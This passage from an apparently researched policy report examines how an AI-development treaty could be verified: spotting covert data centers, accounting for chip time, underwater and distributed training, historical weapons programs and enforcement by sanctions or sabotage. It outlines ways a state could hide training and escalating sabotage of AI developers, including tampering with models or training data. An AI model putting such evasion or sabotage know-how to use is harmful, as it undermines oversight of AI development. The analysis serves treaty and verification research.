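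At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the size of a new electrical substation suggested that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's figures. A count of the cooling equipment gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an announced capacity of 300. Photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI's permits allowed only 15.

But the analysts already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, because the buildings can look too ordinary. The images are most useful during construction. Once a site is finished, they show little change except the cars in the parking lot, and they can't show which chips are inside or what they are computing. Even at Colossus, the range of 200 to 500 megawatts could mean 150,000 to 385,000 H100s.

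Public records help researchers find large projects, but they leave gaps even in the United States, where permits and company documents are freely available. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

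Better sensors may close part of the gap. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take thermal images detailed enough to show individual buildings. Ground instruments can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but they have to be close by, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country.

### Purchases, researchers and informants

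A training site also needs transformers, chillers and networking equipment, and someone has to sell, deliver and install them. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 chips need 292 network switches. Investigators could look for orders for this equipment in sales records, building permits and bank transfers. But legal data centers buy the same things, so an order becomes suspicious only if no declared site accounts for it. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

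Researchers may be easier to follow than equipment. In a LessWrong post about covert projects, MIRI guesses that if the 500 most important AI researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. The post describes these numbers as uncertain gut estimates. If progress does depend that much on so few people, intelligence agencies could check what each of them was doing. The check would produce false alarms, especially soon after a halt, when thousands of researchers would change jobs at once. Someone who stopped publishing might have retired or joined a secret military project unrelated to training AI.

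MIRI also suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to do AI research. The US nuclear industry offers a precedent, with two government inspectors working at each power plant. Auditors would mainly catch companies breaking the rules, not an undeclared government laboratory. Watching people matters because monitoring chips isn't enough to catch research. MIRI cites an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide.

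An insider could reveal a site that shows no signs from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that whistleblower programs have precedents and need no complicated technology. But their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff have the same weakness. Better lie detectors would help, though governments could also abuse them. The AI Futures Project includes them in the follow-up research it wants for *Plan A*.

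Spies can look for informants without the other state's consent, but AI may make this harder. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, expects AI to help governments watch for foreign intelligence officers, though within limits. It also warns that people could use AI to fabricate intelligence reports. A treaty organization would therefore receive fewer true reports and more false ones.

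MIRI's agreement would let the United States and China act on a tip through challenge inspections, which are visits to a site that a member has reason to suspect. Inspectors could see the chips directly, but they would need to know where to look. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whom Koopmanschap and Barten cite, estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. At 1,000 visits a year, inspecting each one once would take 10 to 30 years, and a covert site might not look like a data center.

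A state might refuse an inspection to protect military secrets, so a refusal alone proves little about whether it has a covert program. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could deal with this by making refusal itself a violation. MIRI expects that governments would accept very intrusive inspections, and threaten any state that refused them, if they believed superintelligence would kill everyone. This is plausible, but less worried governments might settle for weaker rules.

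### Forbidden training in declared data centers

A member could also break the treaty using chips it had declared. The building, power supply and staff would all be legal, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing.

One way to find a covert training run is to account for all the chips' working time. The operator records every job, inspectors check that the record is accurate, and the operator shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden run. The margin for error is small. At 40% of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. If inspectors couldn't account for 2% of the work done over a year in a data center with 100,000 H100s, the unexplained work would amount to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than GPT-4's training took. To rule out a run above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations, they would have to account for all but 0.08%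 of the work.

Plan A would leave far more chips running. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centers that owners could declare. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. But if inspectors failed to account for 1% of the 200 million H100-equivalents in the plan's scenario, they would miss 2 million, more than the 1.5 million the AI Futures Project expects a covert program to hide. A cheater would still have to combine small amounts of computing time from many monitored sites.

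Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, so that a cheater who gets past one may still be caught by another:

1. Security features built into AI chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network cables intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work.
3. Power meters and other sensors help inspectors check that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips could have done.
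4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

Each layer, if fully developed, is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement. The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. The other three still need substantial research, and until that is done, a determined state could probably get around them. Meters and network devices help only where inspectors have already found the chips, so the search for hidden sites depends much more on people and on records of where chips went.

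Scher and Thiergart give a rough idea of how soon various methods could be ready.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible at once if inspectors can enter |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Likely to work, with strong precedents |
| Limiting the data that groups of chips can exchange | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Attaching a secure monitoring processor to each chip | Less than two years to design and test one version, then installation |
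| Having chips report their own location | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating some declared jobs to check the results | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Recognizing forbidden training from power use | Probably difficult if a state is trying to cheat |

Scher and Thiergart find limits on data exchange especially promising. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection is enough for answering users' questions in text, but not for sharing the updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but wouldn't have to read a company's code.

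Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of development. The two still think a treaty could start soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues are less confident about the near term. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, their Oxford-based group concludes that states couldn't verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and AI systems that handle military secrets. One of their schemes would put special monitoring hardware in data centers and check the results in a separate facility that both sides had inspected.

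Those five years matter more for Plan A than for MIRI's halt. Inspectors can already turn chips off and confirm that they stay off, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as a reliable last resort. MIRI's halt could fall back on this, though it would mean losing useful AI services. Plan A has no such fallback, because it depends on large training runs continuing under inspection.

### Sites on the seabed

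A state might also put a covert data center underwater, where the sea would cool it. Teague and colleagues examined what it would take to build one with 100,000 H100-equivalents and how outsiders might notice it. They estimate that the site would use 150 to 200 megawatts and consist of 75 to 100 sealed capsules covering 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. The largest underwater installation they describe, a partly submerged one near Shanghai, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

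Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat. In most open coastal water, the surface temperature would rise by less than it varies naturally. But the surface of a calm lake or inlet could warm by 0.7°C or more, which would stand out.

Underwater microphones might pick up the steady hum of a seabed data center's transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometers from shore, so another country would usually need permission to listen, or would have to place its equipment secretly. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so investigators would probably have to survey the seabed with sonar to confirm that the source was a data center.

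Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a site would need. Most carry transponders that report their position. Building so many pressure-resistant capsules would also occupy a shipyard, and satellites can watch the few that have the necessary skills.

Repairs would attract attention too. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Not all of these failures would require someone to touch the hardware, and Microsoft found that servers in an underwater capsule failed an eighth as often as similar ones on land. But when optical connections between chips fail, a person often has to clean or reconnect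 something. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would probably find an underground site or an ordinary industrial building more practical than an underwater site.

### Training spread over many small sites

In distributed training, computers in different places work on the same model and exchange updates. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers. Satellites can reliably recognize a site with about 10,000 chips, twice as many as each of these would have.

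MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) deals with clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, which owners don't have to register under MIRI's agreement. The agreement forbids connecting these clusters for joint training, but an inspector who found one might not be able to tell that it was part of a larger network. Sixteen H100s use only about 21 kilowatts, so neither satellites nor electricity records would single them out.

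MIRI simulated this kind of training and then changed its definition of a cluster. Owners would now also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI calculates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and forces a violator to use five times as many sites. At 16 chips per site, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 6,250 sites, and five times as many would be about 31,000.

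Any of the technicians who set up and maintained all these sites might talk, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the others. MIRI therefore thinks such a network would be highly unlikely to stay secret. The argument is persuasive for tens of thousands of sites, but less so for a few dozen larger ones, which would need far fewer people. MIRI's simulation also extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, and its result would change if a dangerous model needed much less computing power.

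### How likely discovery is

On the optimistic view, a covert program big enough to matter would be too big to keep secret, because it would need hundreds of thousands of chips, hundreds of megawatts of power and a large staff, and a single mistake could expose it. In a LessWrong post, MIRI expects inspectors to find the vast majority of existing chips and nearly all new ones. It guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. MIRI is optimistic that this wouldn't be enough for a serious attempt at superintelligence, and it expects the number to fall as chips wear out.

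Koopmanschap and Barten agree that it would be difficult to disguise 100,000 chips, but they don't think public information can show how difficult. Much depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which they keep secret. Baker and colleagues likewise say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work are. The optimistic case relies most on these methods.

None of these groups proposes a detection rate, the chance per year that someone discovers a covert program. Clymer's 100% is instead the share of known data centers above 10 megawatts that his software recognized, and MIRI and the AI Futures Project estimate how many chips would be hidden.

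But small differences in the rate matter a great deal over a decade. The table shows the chance that a program stays secret if the rate is the same every year.

| Detection rate | Still secret after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 10% a year | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% a year | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 40% a year | 36% | 8% | under 1% |

The detection rate depends on how likely each person is to expose the program, so the size of the staff alone doesn't settle which row is right. Suppose 500 people know about a program, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year. The detection rate is then about 39% a year, and the program is almost certain to be found within a decade. If each person's chance is one in ten thousand, the rate is about 5%, and the program has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Both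 per-person chances are invented, and nobody has measured the real one for AI researchers. The nearest evidence comes from the history of secret weapons programs.

The detection rate probably also changes over time. Satellites are most likely to detect a site during construction, and investigators can trace missing chips most easily while sales records are fresh and sellers still remember their customers. A program that went undetected for two years might therefore be harder to find in its third, unless it had to expand, recruit more people or replace broken equipment. A program that finished building before the treaty began would avoid much of the early risk.

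## What past treaties and secret weapons programs show

Past weapons programs are the best available evidence on how long a covert AI program might last. Governments have hidden forbidden programs for between about four and nearly fifteen years. There is also one fairly clear case of a flawed agreement buying time. North Korea cheated on a deal, but the deal still stopped it from making plutonium for eight years.

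### North Korea

In December 1985, North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, but the treaty had barely restrained it for much of the time in between. In the online exchange that began this dispute, the critic took the test as proof that treaties don't stop determined states, and the commenter replied that 21 years was a long delay.

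Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have 18 months to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but North Korea took more than six years. In that time it started up a reactor that could make plutonium, built a plant to extract the plutonium and began work on two much larger reactors. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) recounts how inspectors soon caught North Korea lying after they arrived in 1992. North Korea showed them less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had extracted all of it in one operation, but laboratory analysis showed that there had been several. American satellite images also revealed two undeclared buildings, probably for nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise the buildings by planting trees, and it refused to let inspectors in.

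In October 1994, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactors and plutonium plant under inspection, and the United States agreed to supply fuel oil and arrange for two modern power reactors worth $4 billion. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear policy expert, says in The World's *The Iran nuclear deal has North Korea written all over it* (2015) that North Korea cheated at various times, but the freeze still lasted eight years.

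North Korea's most serious cheating was a secret program to enrich uranium, an alternative to plutonium for making a bomb. According to the CIA assessment in Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, the program probably began in the late 1990s, and large purchases of material for an enrichment plant revealed it in 2001. Intelligence agencies also raised a false alarm about a suspected secret site at Kumchang-ri, where American inspectors found tunnels unsuitable for a reactor (38 North, *Revisiting the Agreed Framework*, 2015).

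The United States confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002, and the oil deliveries stopped. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that North Korea began breaking the inspectors' seals that December and left the NPT in January 2003. It tested a bomb less than four years after ending the freeze. If it had continued its program in 1994 at the same pace, it would have tested one in about 1998, so the freeze seems to have delayed the test by roughly eight years. This estimate is crude, since North Korea's engineers may have learned useful things during the freeze. The rest of the 21 years was due more to slow construction and late inspections than to any restraint the NPT imposed.

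The freeze may have limited the number of North Korea's bombs more than it delayed the first one. One of the unfinished reactors was due to start in 1995 and could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. His estimate assumes that construction would have gone well.

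North Korea could not quickly make up the lost production when the freeze ended. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Beyond the Agreed Framework* argued in 2002 that North Korea would need at least six years to reach the 50 bombs a year that defenders of the deal feared. Hecker and Serbin (2021), in *North Korea Hinge Points*, estimate that the country had material for only four to six bombs in 2008, about 25 in 2016 and about 45 in 2020. If MIRI's halt collapsed, it might leave a similar shortage of chips, whereas Plan A would not.

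### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons program. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates the violation from March 1975, when the convention took effect. The program came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization.

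In October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main laboratories in the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. He revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Western agencies had evidently suspected something, but the Soviet Union had hidden the program's true size for more than 14 years.

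The Soviet biological weapons program continued after it was exposed. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about it as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but both Western governments said it was still running that September. Three of the military laboratories remained closed to outsiders in 2014.

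The Biological Weapons Convention doesn't appear to have delayed the Soviet program at all. Lack of skill was a bigger obstacle. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Soviet bioscience as so far behind that scientists promoted its military uses partly to bring genetic engineering into the country. After nearly two decades of work, the weapons stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains. The United States had meanwhile destroyed its own stockpile. The critic in the online exchange expects an AI treaty to likewise disarm one side while the other expands.

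The case also gives a rough idea of how often insiders talk. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Biopreparat had 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. If that many worked there throughout, and Pasechnik was the first to defect in 14.5 years, each expert's chance of defecting in a given year was between one in 15,000 and one in 29,000. At that rate, a covert AI program known to 500 people would have a 71% to 84% chance of going ten years without a defector. This estimate rests on a single defection from a country whose citizens couldn't travel freely, and other evidence could also expose an AI program. Still, it suggests that relying on whistleblowers in a closed society is risky.

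### Iraq and Iran

Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while a secret program ran in buildings next door, according to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Iraq had turned to secret uranium enrichment in the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and the program eventually employed thousands of people. Inspectors did not learn how close Iraq had come to a bomb until 1991, after an American-led coalition defeated it in the Gulf War.

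Inspections may have slowed Iraq a little by forcing it to build hidden plants, but the war stopped the program. The IAEA's rules at the time were mainly for checking material that states had declared. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under those rules without inspectors noticing. After the failure in Iraq, the agency took environmental samples more widely and negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure under the stronger rules, though hardly any state has tested them.

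Iran's secret enrichment and heavy-water facilities came to light in 2002. The 2015 deal between Iran, the United States and five other powers limited the program so that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb. That year was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran broke the limits. The delay lasted only as long as Iran kept to the limits. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then openly expanded its program and enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade. Inspectors using their stronger powers also found traces of uranium at three suspected sites, at least some of which other governments had told them about.

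Iran was still not among the nine nuclear-armed states counted in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025), 23 years after its secret nuclear program was exposed. The 2015 deal can account for perhaps three or four of those years. Sanctions, sabotage of its centrifuges and the threat of attack must have contributed, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran may also have preferred to stay close to a bomb without building one, a strategy researchers call hedging. No one can say with any confidence how much each factor mattered.

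These cases are among the worst in the history of arms control, so they probably make treaties look weaker than they are. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT. None acquired them while still a member, and only North Korea did so after leaving. But many other members never wanted a bomb, so their not having one doesn't show that the treaty stopped them.

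### Turning the cases into a detection rate

Allison and Herzog built a mathematical model of secret nuclear programs. They assume that each of about ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance per year of starting one, which gives a worldwide rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. They compare this with the four secret programs discovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. They calculate a rate of 0.11 a year from these, though four discoveries in 34 years is closer to 0.12. Without Iraq and North Korea, whose programs began before 1991, the rate is 0.06.

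The model then multiplies the rate of attempts by the chance of escaping detection and adds up the result over time:

expected undetected programs = rate of attempts × (1 − chance of detection) × years

With 90% detection throughout, that gives an expected 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.05 undetected programs in a decade. Allison and Herzog get higher numbers because they expect AI to make hiding easier. In their mildest scenario, tools for hiding overtake tools for detection after about six years, and the expected number rises to 0.17. With very rapid AI progress, it reaches 0.40. They intend the model for comparing policies, not as a forecast.

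The 90% figure is also less reliable than it looks. It comes from the IAEA's target for noticing when someone removes nuclear material from a site it inspects. Finding an undeclared site is a different task, and inspectors failed at it in Iraq.

None of these numbers measures the chance that a particular covert program is discovered in a given year. If one program started every 20 years and investigators eventually found them all, they would average one discovery every 20 years, whether each program stayed hidden for two years or fifteen. A cheating government therefore can't use 0.05 or 0.11 to estimate how long its secret will last. Converting the 90% to a yearly rate requires assuming how long investigators have to look.

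| Time in which investigators find 90% of programs | Implied detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% a year |
| 2 years | 68% a year |
| 5 years | 37% a year |
| 10 years | 21% a year |
| 20 years | 11% a year |

A more direct estimate comes from dividing the number of discoveries by the total years in hiding. North Korea's enrichment program stayed hidden for about four years, Iraq's for about nine and the Soviet program for 14.5. Three discoveries in 27.5 years is about 11% a year, which matches Allison and Herzog's 0.11 only by coincidence. At that rate, a program has roughly a one-in-three chance of staying hidden for a decade.

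With only three cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 32% a year, which would put the chance of lasting a decade between about 80% and 2%. Iraq's program might have stayed hidden longer without the war, and counting its nine years but not its discovery lowers the estimate to 7%. The calculation also omits any program that nobody has found, as well as Iran's early work, which is left out because it is hard to say when that became a weapons program.

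Baker gives two reasons to think there are few undiscovered nuclear programs. States that build a bomb usually want others to know, because a known bomb deters enemies and brings prestige, and new governments sometimes reveal their predecessors' secret programs. The first reason is weaker for AI, since a government could use a powerful model without telling anyone about it.

### Are chips like plutonium?

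Nuclear material is in some ways easier to control than AI chips. Uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and give off radiation, and getting enough weapon-grade material is the hardest step in making a bomb. By contrast, the world already had AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, most of them doing lawful work. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train medical models or cyberweapons.

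A second bomb takes about as much plutonium as the first, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it using almost no extra resources. Daley (2026) therefore argues in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors have to catch a forbidden training run while it is still under way. Finding the run after someone has copied the model would be too late to serve as a warning.

Chips already in circulation would be especially hard to account for. In 2000, the IAEA thought it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration of nuclear material, and it never got the cooperation to do so. North Korea had only a handful of nuclear facilities, while AI chips are spread over thousands of data centers. But the method that exposed North Korea could work for chips too. Inspectors noticed that the country's plutonium didn't match its waste. For chips, inspectors could compare the number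 produced with the number they can trace.

New chips should be easier to control than parts for uranium enrichment. Centrifuges need strong steel and precise machining, which companies in many countries can provide. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied several states. Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing to make such parts easier to obtain. Nobody can assemble an advanced AI chip this way. Nearly all come from TSMC, which depends on machines that only ASML makes.

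A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also set a precedent for watching factories. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the main chip factories could count new production in a similar way, although chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

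Daley places data centers somewhere between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A large data center is visible from outside, but it may serve companies, scientists and the military at the same time. Research on algorithms seems closer to biotechnology, because a small group can do it in an ordinary building. The Soviet case is therefore a bad sign for a ban on such research, although MIRI's version would at least have inspectors.

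Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI treaties. He thinks governments could reduce most of the foreseeable problems of checking large training runs to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. They would need to develop ways of checking chips without exposing secrets, and start with a limited system that they could strengthen later. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors, extended its checks to other declared facilities, and gained strong powers to look for secret ones only in the 1990s.

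An AI treaty might not have decades to improve. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep revising their methods. They also find that states tend not to demand the special inspections they are entitled to when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. This could be a serious weakness in an agreement led by the United States and China. The researchers suggest that suspicious data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

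### How much doubt to accept

Even a good inspection system leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions couldn't always be distinguished from earthquakes using seismic sensors, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

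Daley argues that each government chose its number by political judgment, not technical calculation. More inspections would give more assurance but also more opportunities for spying. The two governments disagreed about other things too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left underground tests legal, and both countries continued them for decades.

Opponents of a full ban also warned that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique could work, but how well depended on the geology, the construction and what other traces the test left. Opponents assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the technique and the consequences of getting caught.

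Monitoring has since improved greatly. Baker reports that a worldwide network of about 300 sensors has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Yet a comprehensive test ban negotiated in the 1990s has never taken effect, because several countries that must ratify it haven't. Daley warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Analysis good enough to expose a secret training run could also reveal how a rival's laboratories work, so the rival may allow less access, which would again make it harder to tell whether it is complying.

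Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide how many hidden chips to tolerate. A government that insisted on ruling out every disguised site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably have to reject any treaty that inspectors could enforce today. If it accepted the risk of 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents, it would leave a cheater enough chips to repeat Grok 4's training in a month.

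## What happens after discovery, or if the treaty fails

Finding a covert program doesn't stop it. Someone notices something suspicious, and investigators have to confirm it. Governments then have to decide what to do and do it, and their action needs time to work. A treaty holds against a violator only if all of this takes less than the breakout time, which is how long the violator needs to get from what the treaty permits to a dangerous capability:

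suspicion + confirmation + decision + action + effect < breakout time

In past weapons programs, the steps after discovery often took years. The Soviet biological weapons program was still running almost three years after a defector exposed it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but other governments still failed to stop it from testing a bomb nearly four years later.

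### Setting limits by breakout time

A proposal posted online in September 2026 would build this comparison into the treaty. Governments would choose limits that keep everyone at least two to three years away from dangerous AI, instead of freezing AI at today's level or setting a fixed cap on the size of training runs. The proposal counts AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or carry out an attack with biological weapons. The approach is modeled on the 2015 deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country a year away from having enough material for a nuclear bomb.

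The author asks for two to three years because any estimate of breakout time could be badly wrong. If governments need about a year to react, a three-year estimate could be three times the true figure and still leave them enough time. The same error in a one-year estimate would leave them only four months.

According to the proposal, a limit just below the danger level wouldn't be safe, because better models help researchers build the next ones, so progress speeds up as it nears that level. Suppose it takes a year to get from 80% to 100% of a dangerous capability, and each earlier 20-point step takes one and a half times as long as the next. A treaty that permitted AI at the 80% level would leave one year for a response. A limit at 60% would leave two and a half years, and a limit at 40% nearly five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a slightly higher limit could reduce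 the time to respond.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or fewer chips. As an illustration, the author suggests permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 might be about as risky as permitting an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.0, with twice as many chips. The limits would also change with events. If someone leaked a much better algorithm, companies might have to delete the strongest permitted model. If someone released a forbidden model for anyone to download, governments would cut the number of chips each organization could hold.

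The author thinks AI that improves itself is only one to two years away at the present pace, so meeting the target would require undoing some existing progress. Companies would delete GPT-6 and Anthropic's most advanced models. This would set violators back only as far as the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind. For a violator working at a third of the leaders' pace, losing that much progress would add about two years. But inspectors could hardly prove that a government hadn't kept a copy of the deleted models.

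Agreeing on the breakout time would also be difficult. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody knows how much work remains before AI becomes dangerous. Two to three years would be enough mainly against a state that broke the treaty openly, because a covert program uses up part of its breakout time before anyone finds it. The table shows the chance of stopping a covert program in time if governments need a year after discovery to do so.

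| Detection rate | Breakout time of 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 10% | 19% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% a year | 20% | 36% | 59% | 87% |
| 40% a year | 40% | 64% | 87% | 99% |

The few known secret weapons programs were detected at a rate of about 11% a year, though this estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, a three-year breakout time would let governments stop only about one covert program in five. To stop most of them, governments would have to detect programs much faster or set limits that lengthened the breakout time by many years.

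### Sanctions, chips and sabotage

Sanctions are probably the easiest response to agree on, but they work slowly. Russia has endured them for years. A government that believed superintelligence was a year or two away might accept the hardship, expecting to be strong enough afterwards to get the sanctions lifted.

Cutting off a holdout's chip supply works better if its AI program still needs more chips. ASML makes only about 60 of its EUV chipmaking machines a year, with optics that only the German company Zeiss can supply, so a coalition could track every sale. But a holdout could keep using its existing chips, which would last for years. If it already had enough for a dangerous training run, a cutoff would come too late to prevent it.

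Sabotage could work faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a series of escalating steps. Spies begin by reading a developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers then tamper with its model or training data, or make its chips fail more often. If this isn't enough, the attackers openly disable cooling systems and power plants, and might finally bomb the data center. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is the precedent for the quieter steps. Large training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realize anyone had interfered.

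However, sabotage would become harder to repeat. Each attack can reveal the weakness it exploited, and after a few attacks a developer would disconnect its computers from outside networks and screen its staff more carefully. A covert program would probably have done both from the start.

### How long strikes would delay a program

A simulation published in 2026 estimates how far attacks on computing hardware would set back the United States or China. It sets a total amount of training compute that superintelligence might require, allowing for better algorithms, and calculates when each country would reach it with and without an attack. The inputs include Dean's forecast of chip production, Epoch AI's data on large data centers, and the AI Futures Project's estimates of the extent to which computing power speeds up research. The simulation assumes that China has 9% of the world's AI computing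 power at the time of the attack, and that the attacked country keeps racing and builds data centers as planned.

| Attack | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50% to 90% of a country's AI chips | Very little delay |
| Destroy the most advanced chip factories | Nearly ten times as much delay at best, but only if the attack comes early |
| Destroy both | Similar delay at best, but a late attack still works fairly well |
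| Destroy both, then 90% of new chips every month | Much longer delay |

None of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years when carried out in the last year of development. The author's rough estimate for all strikes is a delay of one to five years.

Destroying chips achieves little because the country keeps getting new ones. If its stock doubles every year, the country needs only 11 months to return to its old level after an attack that destroys 90% of its chips. Two years after the attack, it is about four months behind where it would have been. The government could also take over the surviving chips and give nine-tenths of them to the leading company. In the simulation, if that company uses them only for research, this almost cancels the delay from attacking both data centers and factories. If only the factories are attacked, the company could even have more chips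 for research than it would otherwise have had.

A treaty could make strikes more effective, because a violator would have trouble replacing its losses. A covert program that lost 90% of its 500,000 hidden chips would need nearly ten months to repeat Grok 4's training, instead of one. But attackers would have to know where the chips were. The simulation's author expects that even an attack on known American or Chinese sites would involve several dozen targets. A violator might also hide its program better after a strike, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its reactor.

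### Enforcing a treaty against a nuclear power

Nobody has bombed a nuclear-armed state to enforce an arms control treaty. Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons. Western governments responded to the Soviet biological weapons program mainly with private complaints. An AI treaty would have to restrain the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. So do Russia and India, two of the three holdouts that the LessWrong commenter named.

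Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack can restrain even great powers. If one state is about to build superintelligence, its rivals have to fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of the AI. That gives them a strong reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to begin. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and argue that it already exists without a treaty. They call a voluntary halt "toothless" without verification, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they intend the standoff to gain time for better arrangements, not to last for decades.

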